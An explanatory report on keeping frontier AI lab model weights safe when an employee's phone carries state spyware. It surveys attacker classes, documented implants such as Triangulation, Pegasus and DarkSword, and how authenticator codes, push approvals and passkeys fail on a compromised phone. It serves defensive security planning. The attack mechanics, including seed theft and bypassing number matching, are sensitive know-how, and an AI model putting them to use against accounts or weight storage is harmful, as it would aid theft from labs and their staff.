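# Designing frontier lab access so that a compromised employee phone does not expose model weights

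## Model weights, phone implants and what it means to trust a phone

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. A model's weights are the very large set of numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Some lab employees need access to the systems that hold the weights, and they may confirm their identity with a phone, by typing in a code it displays or tapping a button on its screen. Intelligence services can put spyware on a chosen person's phone. The design problem is to arrange sign-in, devices and approvals so that an employee can carry a compromised phone for months without exposing the weights.

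### What the weights are and why a state would want them

During training, a cluster of computers repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. After training, the weights determine how the model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that supplies much of the vocabulary in this field, describes them as an AI company's "crown jewels" because they are the product of everything the company spent on computing power, data and research.

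The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. RAND put the size of 2024's frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow. This size helps the defender because a thief has to move all that data out, and a lab can watch for large transfers. It also means that the weights are on servers, not on anyone's phone, so an attacker who controls a phone still has to get from there to the servers.

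A lab cannot cut those servers off completely, because customers query the models over the internet around the clock and the machines that hold the weights have to stay connected to that service. Researchers and engineers also need access to work with the weights, although RAND observes that most of that work does not require the ability to read out the whole file.

Stolen weights are useful to a thief immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up mainly about the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, points out that the thief can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose) without any research spending. By RAND's account, the thief needs only two things besides the weights, which are computers to run the model on and the model's architecture. The architecture is the layout into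 which the numbers fit, and the thief might infer it from the weights. In RAND's 2024 figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief also escapes whatever restrictions and monitoring the lab applies to its customers.

States have noticed these capabilities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. In early December, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reported that unreleased models from the two labs had found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems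 behind online encryption. Such a model would clearly be useful to an intelligence service that reads other people's communications.

In the same month as Chen's remarks, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that China-based AI companies were using distillation against American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them. The warning is evidence that there is demand for these capabilities, but not that anyone has stolen weights. Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query, so a foreign state that wants the capabilities of an unreleased model has to build its own equivalent or steal from the lab.

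### Attacker classes and security levels

The protection that model weights need depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI labs, and catalogued 38 ways to steal weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. It then sorted attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same scale in 2026.

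| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts them |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely thwarts them |
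| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely thwarts most |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most |

Insiders are an awkward fit for the third row because they have far less money and expertise than a syndicate. But they start with access, and RAND judged that robust defence against either group takes a similar investment.

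OC4 matters most for phones. Its 100 people include hackers and specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical operations. They have legal cover, infrastructure their state has already built, and the power to intercept communications. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 such operations a year. That frequency matters more than the budget, because a lab can be targeted without being one of the few targets a great power cares about most. A company that trains models of interest to intelligence services should assume that it is among the top hundred.

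RAND warns that the price of developing the tools, often used to estimate an attack's difficulty, overstates the cost to a state, because a state builds a capability once and uses it many times, so the next target costs it comparatively little.

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported security assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic disputes how the report characterised the assessments and objects that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection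 has some merit, but in its own August risk report Anthropic placed state attackers who chain together novel zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) outside the scope of its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that standard.

### Implants and phone trust

An implant is spyware that runs on a device with enough privilege to read other apps' data and use the device's sensors. A zero-click attack installs an implant without any action by the phone's owner, so training staff to avoid suspicious links and attachments does not stop it.

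A system relies on phone trust wherever it grants access or accepts an approval because of something it receives from a phone, such as a code or a tap on "approve". It treats this as proof that the right person is present and agrees. If an implant can read or produce the same code or tap, it no longer proves this, and the system cannot detect the problem.

Whether a lab trusts a phone is separate from whether an employee owns or carries one. Suppose a researcher carries a personal phone all day but signs in to work with a separate piece of hardware. If no work system accepts anything from the phone as proof, the lab has no phone trust, at least for that account. A colleague might leave their phone at home every day, but if the help desk will reset their password after sending a text message to that phone, the lab still trusts it. Banning phones from the office would not fix this. Better sign-in,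 in turn, would not stop an implant on the first researcher's phone from recording conversations in the room.

### The argument, and where designers break it

The case for worrying about phones has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A capable state can implant the phone of a chosen person.
2. Lab staff carry phones.
3. Some route to the weights accepts a signal from a phone as proof of who is asking.
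4. So an implant can open that route.

The first premise is well supported. In October 2026, The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported with high confidence that the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, had been hacked earlier that year with Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. Weeks later, Apple sent a new round of spyware warnings to users in 99 countries (Smalley, *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware*, 2026). One journalist in Turkey said it was the third such warning that year. Company employees have also been targets. The US Indian Health Service's *December2025 DIS Newsletter* (2025) recounts a campaign, reported by the security firm Kaspersky in 2023, that took over employees' iPhones through invisible messages.

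The second premise hardly needs evidence. Whether the third is true depends on the lab, and outsiders can rarely check because labs have good reasons to keep their security details private.

An attacker who uses a compromised phone to sign in as an employee gets only the access that employee's account has, and must still find the weights and move terabytes of data past any limits and approvals the lab has set. But the attacker has in effect become an insider with a state's resources, and so is a greater threat than the insiders RAND had in mind for OC3.

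A lab should make some effort to keep implants off its employees' phones. Installing updates promptly and using Apple's Lockdown Mode, a setting meant to guard against spyware, make an attack harder. They also help protect private conversations, which changes to sign-in cannot do. But the lab cannot be sure the phones are free of implants, because it does not write their software, usually does not own them, and cannot reliably tell a clean phone from one with a well-made implant.

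A lab is also unlikely to keep every employee's phone free of implants. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 employees have some access to the weights and that each of their phones has a 1 per cent chance of picking up an implant in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 300 phones stay clean that year is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. If the risk per phone is a tenth of that, the chance of at least one implant is still about 26 per cent. Independence is a simplification because real attackers choose their targets, but choosing helps them, since they need only one phone that belongs to the right person.

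The second premise helps even less. A lab can ban phones from certain rooms, and may want to in order to protect the conversations there. But it cannot stop its staff from owning phones, and a sign-in system that accepts a phone will also accept it when the employee is at home.

The third premise is the only one the lab fully controls, because whether a system accepts a phone as proof is a setting the lab chose. The lab can look up that setting, change it and test the change without knowing whose phone is compromised or how. The change also works against undiscovered spyware, since it does not depend on the phone's defences.

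The premise is true if even one route accepts a phone, so a lab that wants to make it false has to make sure none does. The routes include the main sign-in page, the procedure for a lost password, contractors' accounts, and the accounts of administrators who can change the sign-in rules for everyone else. If a lab gives every researcher strong sign-in but leaves text-message recovery switched on, the premise is still true. RAND's catalogue includes two attacks that use such weaker routes, one through alternative, less secure ways of signing in and the other through extra, less secure copies of sensitive data.

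An implant also keeps much of its value after the third premise is broken. Messages, room audio and location can still reveal algorithmic insights or show a recruiter which employee has debts. RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal weights, and a phone is a good place to look for leverage. Removing trust in the phone closes only one path, but that path would otherwise let an attacker act as the employee without the employee's knowledge.

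### What is public about states and lab staff

By late 2026 the labs were preparing to defend against foreign intelligence services. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic made 33 counterintelligence hires between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI made 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board.

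*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has brought in former US intelligence personnel to look for threats among its employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Hiring on this scale shows what the labs fear and are willing to pay to prevent, but it is weaker evidence of what has happened to them, because companies growing this fast hire more people in every role.

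The more direct evidence concerns people rather than phones. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities have applied for jobs there, that it expects more to do so, and that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer faced charges in October 2026 of secretly installing a recording device. Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia after admitting to an affair with a woman who US officials believe worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage, and Ma reports that Nvidia's board does not think the affair compromised company secrets.

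No public report as of early December 2026 confirms spyware on a frontier lab employee's phone. The nearest case is from June 2025, when the mobile security company iVerify (2025) reported suspicious crashes on iPhones belonging to people connected with political campaigns, media organisations, governments and AI companies in the United States and the European Union. It believed that an attacker had targeted six phones and saw clear signs that the attacker had succeeded on two. All the owners had previously been targets of the Chinese Communist Party or had done something to attract its interest. The company did not say which phones belonged to people in AI or name their employers, and it acknowledged that its evidence was not proof.

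Apple rejects the finding. Its head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, told Axios (*Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S*, 2025) that the flaw was a conventional software bug that Apple had since fixed, and that Apple knew of no credible sign that anyone had used it in an attack. An attack is still suspected but unconfirmed. Apple has data from far more iPhones than iVerify does, but it also has a commercial interest in finding no attack.

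The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running state intrusions go undetected for years. If Apple sends an employee a warning, neither the employee nor the employer has to make it public.

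## What an implant on a phone can copy, use and observe

An implant lets its operator copy data off a phone, such as saved passwords, message archives and browser cookies. The operator can also use a secret on the phone, for example by making the phone sign a login request, even if the secret cannot leave the hardware that holds it. Finally, the operator can observe the owner's surroundings through the microphone, camera and location sensors.

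An attacker can use a copied password from any computer until somebody changes it, even after the implant is gone. To use a secret without copying it off the phone, the attacker needs a live implant and a phone that is switched on and connected. Observation also stops when the implant is gone, though the attacker keeps the recordings. Using a secret on the phone is harder to detect because the request comes from the employee's own device on its usual network, whereas an attacker may use a copied password from a country the employee has never visited.

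### Why app permissions and sandboxes do not help

Each app on a phone normally runs in a sandbox, which lets it read its own files but not those of other apps, and it needs the owner's permission to use the microphone or location sensors. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces these limits. An attacker who controls the kernel can switch them off for any program without a permission prompt appearing, because the attacker also controls the software that would show it.

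Sandboxes make the kernel harder to reach. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes DarkSword, an attack on iPhones that starts when the owner opens a web page. One flaw lets the attacker run code inside the browser's most restricted compartment. Other flaws let the attacker move into the process that handles graphics and then into a media service with wider rights, where a flaw in the kernel gives access to the whole phone. DarkSword uses six flaws in all. The sandboxes forced its developers to find more flaws, but they do not limit what an attacker can do after getting through.

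End-to-end encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but the messaging app has to decrypt the message to display it, and an implant can read it then.

A security chip offers more protection. It is a small processor that runs separately from the phone's main one (Apple calls its version the Secure Enclave), and it can create a cryptographic key that never leaves it. When an app needs data signed, the main processor sends the data to the chip, which returns a signature. An implant in the kernel cannot extract the key because the chip has no command that outputs it. But requests reach the chip through the kernel, so the implant can submit its own, and the chip cannot distinguish them from the owner's.

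An app can make the chip require a fingerprint, face scan or passcode before each signature. The implant may then have to wait until the owner approves something before it can get a signature. But the owner may not know what they are approving, because the chip does not control what the main screen shows. An implant could display a harmless request while submitting a different one.

### Operation Triangulation

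The best-documented attack on a company's staff through their phones is Operation Triangulation, which targeted Kaspersky's employees. *A matter of triangulation* (Kaspersky, 2023) disclosed that attackers had put spyware on iPhones belonging to the company's middle and top management. The attackers sent invisible messages, each with an attachment that exploited several flaws in the phone's software. Kaspersky counted several dozen infected phones among senior employees. It later added that the victims included researchers, that they worked in Russia, Europe, the Middle East, Turkey and Africa, and that Kaspersky was not the only target.

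None of the infected phones raised an alarm. Kaspersky's network monitoring picked up an anomaly in traffic from Apple devices at the beginning of 2023, and its analysts traced it to the implants. Fortune (2023) noted that, by the company's timeline, the hack had by then gone undetected for years. Kaspersky's staff hunt for spyware professionally and still missed it for that long, so an AI lab should not count on its researchers to notice an implant on their own phones.

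Kaspersky analyzed the main implant on its research blog, Securelist, and found 24 commands. One waits until the owner unlocks the phone and then copies the contents of the keychain, the iPhone's protected store for passwords, keys and certificates. The keychain is encrypted, and the security chip helps protect it, but an unlocked phone has to decrypt entries so that apps can use them. The implant let the phone decrypt the entries and then copied them, which would not have worked on a key that never leaves the chip.

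Other commands report the phone's coordinates, speed and direction, or monitor folders and upload new files whose names match a pattern. The operators could also load modules that, according to a later Securelist analysis, took data from WhatsApp, SMS and Telegram and from the databases in which many iPhone apps keep their records. One module collected information about the owner's photos, including any text the phone had recognised in them. If a researcher photographs whiteboards, that text could include algorithmic insights.

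The analysts inferred from the microphone module's name that it recorded for three hours by default. It recorded only when the battery was above 10 per cent, and the operators could set it to stop when the screen came on. The location module got past the permission system by impersonating a part of iOS that already had permission. If satellite positioning was unavailable, it used nearby phone masts to estimate the phone's location.

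The implant ran only in the phone's working memory, so a reboot erased it and its traces, and the attackers had to send another invisible message to reinfect the phone. Without a reboot, the implant removed itself after 30 days unless the attackers extended that period. They also copied and deleted crash logs that might have revealed the attack, and checked each phone before infecting it to avoid exposing their tools to security researchers.

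Kaspersky was both the victim and the investigator, so the count of infected phones relies on its own report. The attack itself has independent support, because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a different set of iPhone attack tools that exploits two of the same flaws. Google's findings do not show who was behind Triangulation, and Kaspersky did not name a culprit. Russia's security service suggested that Apple had helped American intelligence, which Apple denied.

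### Pegasus and Graphite

The makers of Pegasus and Graphite sell to governments, so a state can buy an implant it could not build itself. The Belgrade rector's phone was one of several targets in Serbia. The Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) reports high-confidence signs that someone infected a student's iPhone with Pegasus between December 2025 and January 2026, again through a zero-click attack on iMessage. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian partner organisation, documented at least 14 people who had received Apple's warnings. A warning strongly suggests targeting but does not confirm infection.

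According to the Citizen Lab, an attacker using Pegasus can do anything the phone's user can do, and can also covertly switch on the microphone and camera. So the attacker can open an authenticator app, read its codes and approve sign-in requests.

The researchers believe Apple had fixed the flaw by iOS 18.4.1, released in April 2025. If they are right, the student's phone was more than half a year behind on updates, and installing them would have blocked this attack.

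Paragon's Graphite spyware reached at least two journalists' iPhones. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Journalists Targeted by Paragon Spyware, Citizen Lab Confirms* reports that Apple sent a group of users a warning on 29 April 2025, after which the two journalists handed over their phones for analysis. One was Ciro Pellegrino of the Italian outlet Fanpage.it, and the other remains anonymous. The attack used a malicious photo or video shared through an iCloud link. Apple had fixed the underlying flaw in February with iOS 18.3.1, more than two months before the warning.

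The Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* concludes that a single Paragon customer targeted both journalists. Pellegrino's editor, Francesco Cancellato, had received a warning from WhatsApp in January 2025. Particle.news' *Citizen Lab Finds Paragon Graphite Spyware Infected Two Journalists*, an automated news summary, reports that WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people that month. The Citizen Lab examined Cancellato's Android phone and could not confirm an infection. An infection remains possible because phone implants generally do not persist and leave few traces, according to CERT-FR (2025), the French government's computer emergency team.

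### Exploit kits and infected advertisements

By 2025 tools of this quality were passing from one attacker to another. The exploit kit Coruna, a package of ready-made attacks, contains 23 exploits for iPhones running iOS 13 to 17.2.1. In February 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a customer of a surveillance company using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it on fake financial sites.

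The criminals' implant targeted cryptocurrency by searching notes for phrases such as "backup phrase" and reading QR codes in stored images. Reading QR codes would also work against sign-in codes. Many services show a QR code when an employee sets up an authenticator app, which contains the code seed, the secret from which the app computes every later code. An employee who saved a screenshot of that QR code has a copy of the seed in their photos.

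DarkSword appeared in November 2025 and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw several groups use it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine, with three different implants. One of these, which Google calls GHOSTBLADE, collects what data it can and sends it off, but does not run continuously. The data includes the keychain, iMessage, WhatsApp and Telegram data, mail indexes, browser cookies, notes, the calendar, location history and Wi-Fi passwords. Another implant, GHOSTKNIFE, can also take screenshots and record from the microphone. Both delete crash reports.

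An attacker may not need the target to open a website. The Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) provides the first technical proof that attackers have infected devices through targeted advertisements. An Israeli company, Discover-Tech, bought advertising space for spyware firms, and the spyware could infect a target's device as soon as the advertisement appeared on it. The broadcaster Al Jazeera had at least 45 infected devices in 2024 and 2025, according to a CBC News report quoted in Heer's *How Targeted Ads Become a Pipeline for Zero-Click Mercenary Spyware* (2026). The published counts do not separate phones from computers.

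Smalley (2026) reports in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say* that the advertisements also appeared on NATO and US Department of Defense networks. The company used most of them to track and profile people, so a device that displayed one was not necessarily infected. But the profiling alone is useful to an attacker who wants to find the phones of a particular lab's staff.

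Apple's checks on apps also miss some spyware. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reports that spyware posing as a support app stayed on the store for six months and targeted users in Italy.

The best available figures on how common infections are come from iVerify, which sells phone security and so benefits from alarm about infections. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company found 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans of business phones. At that rate, scanning 300 phones once each would have about a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one infection. Many of the infected phones belonged to rank-and-file employees, so protecting only executives would miss them.

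About 75 per cent of iVerify's detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, often to steal passwords or cryptocurrency. These criminals were probably not looking for model weights, but they could sell a lab employee's password to someone who is.

### What each power gives the attacker

The table shows what an implant can copy, use or observe on a typical lab employee's phone. Entries that name an implant are based on published analyses, and the others follow from what control of the kernel allows. A passkey is a cryptographic sign-in credential bound to one website, and a session token is data a device keeps after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again.

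| On the phone | Copy | Use in place | Observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code seeds | Yes, from the app's storage or a saved set-up image | Yes, by having the app produce a code | The current code, by screenshot |
| Passkeys | Possible if synced between devices; no if the key stays in the security chip | Yes, but may have to wait for a fingerprint, face or passcode | Which sites the owner signs in to |
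| Session tokens | Yes; GHOSTBLADE took browser cookies | Yes, through the phone's own browser and apps | Pages the owner opens |
| Chats | Yes; Triangulation took WhatsApp, SMS and Telegram data | Yes, by sending messages as the owner | Conversations on the screen |
| Email | Yes; GHOSTBLADE took mail indexes | Yes, by sending mail or opening password-reset links | Messages on the screen |
| Audio | Stored voice notes and recordings | Little value for sign-in | Live sound; Triangulation recorded three hours by default |
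| Camera | Stored photos, including any text in them | Little value for sign-in | Live pictures; Pegasus can switch the camera on |
| Location | Past movements; GHOSTBLADE took location history | Yes, if a system checks the phone's position at sign-in | Live position; Triangulation tracked speed and direction |

Only a passkey held in the phone's security chip resists copying, and an implant can still use it on the phone. Moving a secret into the chip therefore shortens an attack but does not prevent it. Discussions of sign-in usually give too little attention to chats and email. An attacker who can send messages as a researcher can ask a colleague for a file or an approval, and the colleague has no reason to doubt who is asking.

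### What hardening modes change

Apple's Lockdown Mode removes features that attackers often exploit. It blocks most types of message attachment, turns off link previews and disables a component that speeds up web pages by compiling their code as they run. These restrictions match the known attacks quite well. Triangulation arrived as a message attachment, and Securelist told a reader that Lockdown Mode could help protect against it. Both browser flaws that DarkSword uses to begin an attack are in the disabled compiling component. Coruna stops if it detects that the mode is on.

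Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, guards against memory corruption, which many attacks depend on. Memory corruption happens when a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. The phone attaches a small secret tag to each block of memory and stops any program that tries to use a block without the matching tag. The owner does not have to switch anything on or give up any features.

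Four of DarkSword's six flaws were memory corruption, so this protection addresses a large part of the problem. It does not address logic errors, such as the one Graphite exploited, because the software is correctly following faulty instructions and no tag would mismatch.

Google's Advanced Protection, added in Android 16 in 2025, is a single setting that stops the owner from installing apps from unknown sources, turns on memory tagging on phones that support it, and restarts a phone that has been locked for 72 hours. The restart removes an implant that runs only in memory, but an employee who uses their phone every day will never trigger it. Google also designed an intrusion log that keeps encrypted records off the phone. This would help investigators, because Triangulation's operators and both DarkSword implants described above erased evidence from the phone.

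Published evidence gives some support to the view that an updated phone with every protection switched on is safe enough to authenticate its owner. Coruna does not work on current versions of iOS, and iVerify found fewer infections per scan on business phones than on consumers' phones, which it attributes partly to employers enforcing updates. None of the analyses described here documents an infection of a phone in Lockdown Mode.

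That last point is weaker than it looks. Investigators mostly examine phones that have produced a warning or unusual traffic, so they are least likely to see an attack good enough to defeat a hardened phone. Coruna's developers may also have made it stop on phones in Lockdown Mode out of caution, since people who use that mode are more likely to have their phones examined, but a state that wants access to a particular researcher's phone has a reason to keep trying.

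Attackers have also got past strong protections. Triangulation bypassed the iPhone's hardware-based memory protections by exploiting a hardware feature that was not publicly known, according to an article quoted in Schneier's *Entries Tagged "Kaspersky"*. Boris Larin of Kaspersky said that newer Apple chips make phones much more resilient but "not invulnerable". iOS also has defences that stop unapproved programs from running. DarkSword's developers avoided these defences by writing the entire attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages, so they never had to run such a program.

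Updates also give limited protection. Three of DarkSword's six flaws were zero-days, so Apple had no fix when attackers began using them. iOS 26 was already out, and the versions of DarkSword that Google saw did not work on it, but Apple had to fix the same flaws there too.

Hardening phones is still worthwhile. If it cut the yearly risk per phone from 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the chance of at least one implant among 300 independent phones in a given year would fall from about 26 per cent to about 3 per cent. However, nobody has measured the real reduction, and it is probably smallest against the states that labs worry about most, so a hardened phone is still not good proof of who is signing in.

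### A phone implanted for one day

Suppose an implant runs on a researcher's phone from Monday morning until the researcher restarts the phone on Tuesday morning. The restart removes the implant because it existed only in memory, as Triangulation's did. The attacker can no longer listen, watch, track the phone or make its security chip sign anything.

The attacker keeps everything the implant copied. GHOSTBLADE needed only one collection run, so a day is plenty of time. Passwords work until the researcher changes them, and code seeds work until the researcher sets up the authenticator app again with a new seed. A copied passkey works until someone removes it from the account. Session tokens last until they expire or the service cancels them, which can take weeks. No reset can take back the copied messages, notes, photos and recordings.

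Changes the attacker made in the researcher's name on Monday also survive a restart, because they are stored on the services' servers. The attacker may have used the phone to link another computer to a chat account, change a recovery address or add a new sign-in method to a work account. The attacker may have approved one of these changes with a key that never left the chip, so a lab has to review the account's activity that day as well as replace its secrets.

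The attacker may also be able to infect the phone again, because the restart did not fix the flaw. With a zero-click attack, this takes little more than sending another message. The researcher needs to install an update that fixes the flaw, if Apple or Google has released one. The restart has probably destroyed much of the evidence, so the lab may never learn that the phone was infected on Monday. If it does find out, it should cancel sessions and replace passwords from a different device, because a phone that is infected again will give the attacker the new passwords too.

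## Authenticator apps, push approvals and passkeys on a compromised phone

An employee can sign in with a phone by reading a code from it, approving a request on it, or having it sign a message with a cryptographic key. Codes and approvals usually supplement a password, which an implant may already have copied from the phone. The methods differ in what an implant can take and how long the attacker can keep using it.

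### One-time codes

An authenticator app and the lab's sign-in server both keep a copy of the code seed. Each computes codes from it and the current time, so the app needs no network connection. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, define the calculation, which for a six-digit code comes to:

code = Truncate(HMAC(K, T)), where T = Unix time ÷ 30, rounded down

K is the seed. Unix time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so T goes up by one every 30 seconds. HMAC is a keyed hash. It scrambles a key and a message into an output, usually 20 bytes long, from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. Truncate uses the last four bits of that output to choose a starting position, reads four bytes from there, drops the first bit and keeps the last six digits of the resulting number.

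The specification includes a public test seed, the text "12345678901234567890". At 59 seconds past midnight on 1 January 1970, T was 1. The four bytes chosen from the hash make the number 1,094,287,082, so the code was 287082. The same seed gives these codes at other times:

| Time (UTC) | T | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1970, 00:00:59 | 1 | 287082 |
| 18 March 2005, 01:58:29 | 37,037,036 | 081804 |
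| 18 March 2005, 01:58:31 | 37,037,037 | 050471 |
| 18 May 2033, 03:33:20 | 66,666,666 | 279037 |
| 11 October 2603, 11:33:20 | 666,666,666 | 353130 |

The two codes from 2005 are two seconds apart and look unrelated, so someone who has seen old codes cannot guess the next one. But the only input besides the seed is the time, so someone who has the seed can work out now which code the server will accept at a given moment in 2033, unless the lab replaces the seed first.

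The server must accept each code only once, and M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one extra interval for delays. An attacker who reads a code off the screen therefore has about a minute to use it, and must do so before the owner does. These limits do not hinder an attacker who has copied the seed, because they can wait for the next interval and generate a new code. The owner's codes also keep working, so nothing on the phone reveals the theft. Some apps ask for a fingerprint before they show a code, but an attacker with the seed can generate codes on their own computer without one.

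Other copies of the seed need protection too. The server needs one to check codes, and *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the sign-in rules that the US standards agency NIST writes for government systems, allows users to back up their seeds to a cloud service.

### Text-message codes

Text-message codes are better than an authenticator app in one respect, which is that there is no seed to steal. The server picks a random number and sends it to the employee's phone, so an implant has to be running when the message arrives. If the implant is on the phone for only one day, the attacker gets no codes after that day.

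But a state may not need an implant to read text messages. RAND's OC4 attackers can intercept communications, and an attacker can persuade a phone company to redirect the employee's number. Temoshok and colleagues class text messages and phone calls as the only "restricted" sign-in methods. An organisation that uses them must offer an alternative, warn users about the risks and plan for when NIST no longer accepts them.

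### Push approvals

In a push approval, the server sends a request to an app on the phone and the owner approves it there. The app holds a key that identifies it to the server. In the simplest version, the owner only taps "approve".

Attackers who had stolen passwords learned to send repeated approval requests until the owner accepted one to make them stop. Temoshok and colleagues call this authentication fatigue, and it is why they no longer accept a plain approve button. They also reject prompts that ask the owner to confirm that two numbers match, since people tend to approve without looking.

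They accept number matching, in which the sign-in page displays a number that the owner must enter in the app. Choosing the number from a short list does not count because the owner could guess it. They also recommend limiting how many requests the server sends.

Number matching stops fatigue attacks because the owner cannot see the attacker's screen and does not know what to type. It does not stop an attacker with an implant on the phone, who can start the sign-in, read the number and use the implant to enter it in the app, possibly without the owner seeing a notification. Entering the correct number proves only that whoever controls the phone can also see the sign-in page.

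A fake website can also get around number matching by passing the employee's password to the real site and showing the employee the number that comes back. The employee, who believes the page is real, types the number into the app and approves the attacker's sign-in. Codes have the same weakness, because an employee can type one into the fake page.

Unless the app keeps its key in the phone's security chip, the attacker can also copy the key and answer requests from another device.

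### How a passkey works

A passkey is a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026) defines the standard, usually called WebAuthn, that websites and browsers follow. The authenticator, which holds the private key, can be part of the phone or laptop, a program, or a separate device such as a hardware security key.

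Registration creates the passkey:

1. The employee signs in some other way and asks to add a passkey. The server sends the browser a random number, called a challenge, with details of the site and the account.
2. The browser checks that the request comes from the site it names and passes it to the authenticator.
3. The authenticator asks for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN and creates a key pair for that site alone.
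4. The authenticator keeps the private key and returns the public key. It may add an attestation, a signed statement about what kind of device made the key.
5. The server saves the public key with the employee's account.

Signing in uses the passkey:

1. The server sends a new challenge.
2. The browser writes down the challenge and the web address that asked for the signature, and sends the authenticator a hash of this record.
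3. The authenticator finds the key for that site and asks the employee to approve.
4. The authenticator signs the hash together with some data of its own, which includes whether it checked the employee's fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. The server checks the signature, the challenge and the address. If all are right, it gives the browser a session token.

With passkeys, the server holds no secret that would let a thief sign in, unlike a server that stores the seeds for authenticator codes. A thief also can't reuse an old signature, because each sign-in has a different challenge.

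A false website cannot use a passkey to sign in as the employee, because the authenticator has no key for the false site's address and the real server would reject a signature that named it. Temoshok and colleagues define phishing resistance as preventing an impostor site from obtaining secrets or valid sign-in responses "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Passkeys meet this definition, but codes and push approvals do not, because they rely on a person noticing that the page is wrong.

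WebAuthn ties each signature to the name of the site, while US government smart cards tie it to the particular encrypted connection. NIST considers the smart card method more secure because it also defeats an attacker who has obtained a fraudulent certificate for the site's real name. A state is more likely than a criminal to obtain such a certificate, so a lab has some reason to care about the difference.

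Passkeys protect an account only if it no longer accepts weaker methods. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, describe a false page that hides the passkey option and asks for a password instead. They rate this attack as easy to set up. (FIDO2 is the name for WebAuthn together with the protocol that connects browsers to authenticators.)

### False websites and false devices

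A passkey on a phone resists phishing, so it protects an employee who is sent to a fake website. The protection is only partial if the phone is compromised, because someone else then controls a device that the employee still owns and carries.

WebAuthn relies on both the browser and the authenticator to prevent phishing, and its design assumes that the browser reports the web address correctly. On a compromised phone, the attacker controls the browser and every route to the authenticator, so they can get a challenge from the real server and request a signature that names the correct address. The signature passes every check because the website is real.

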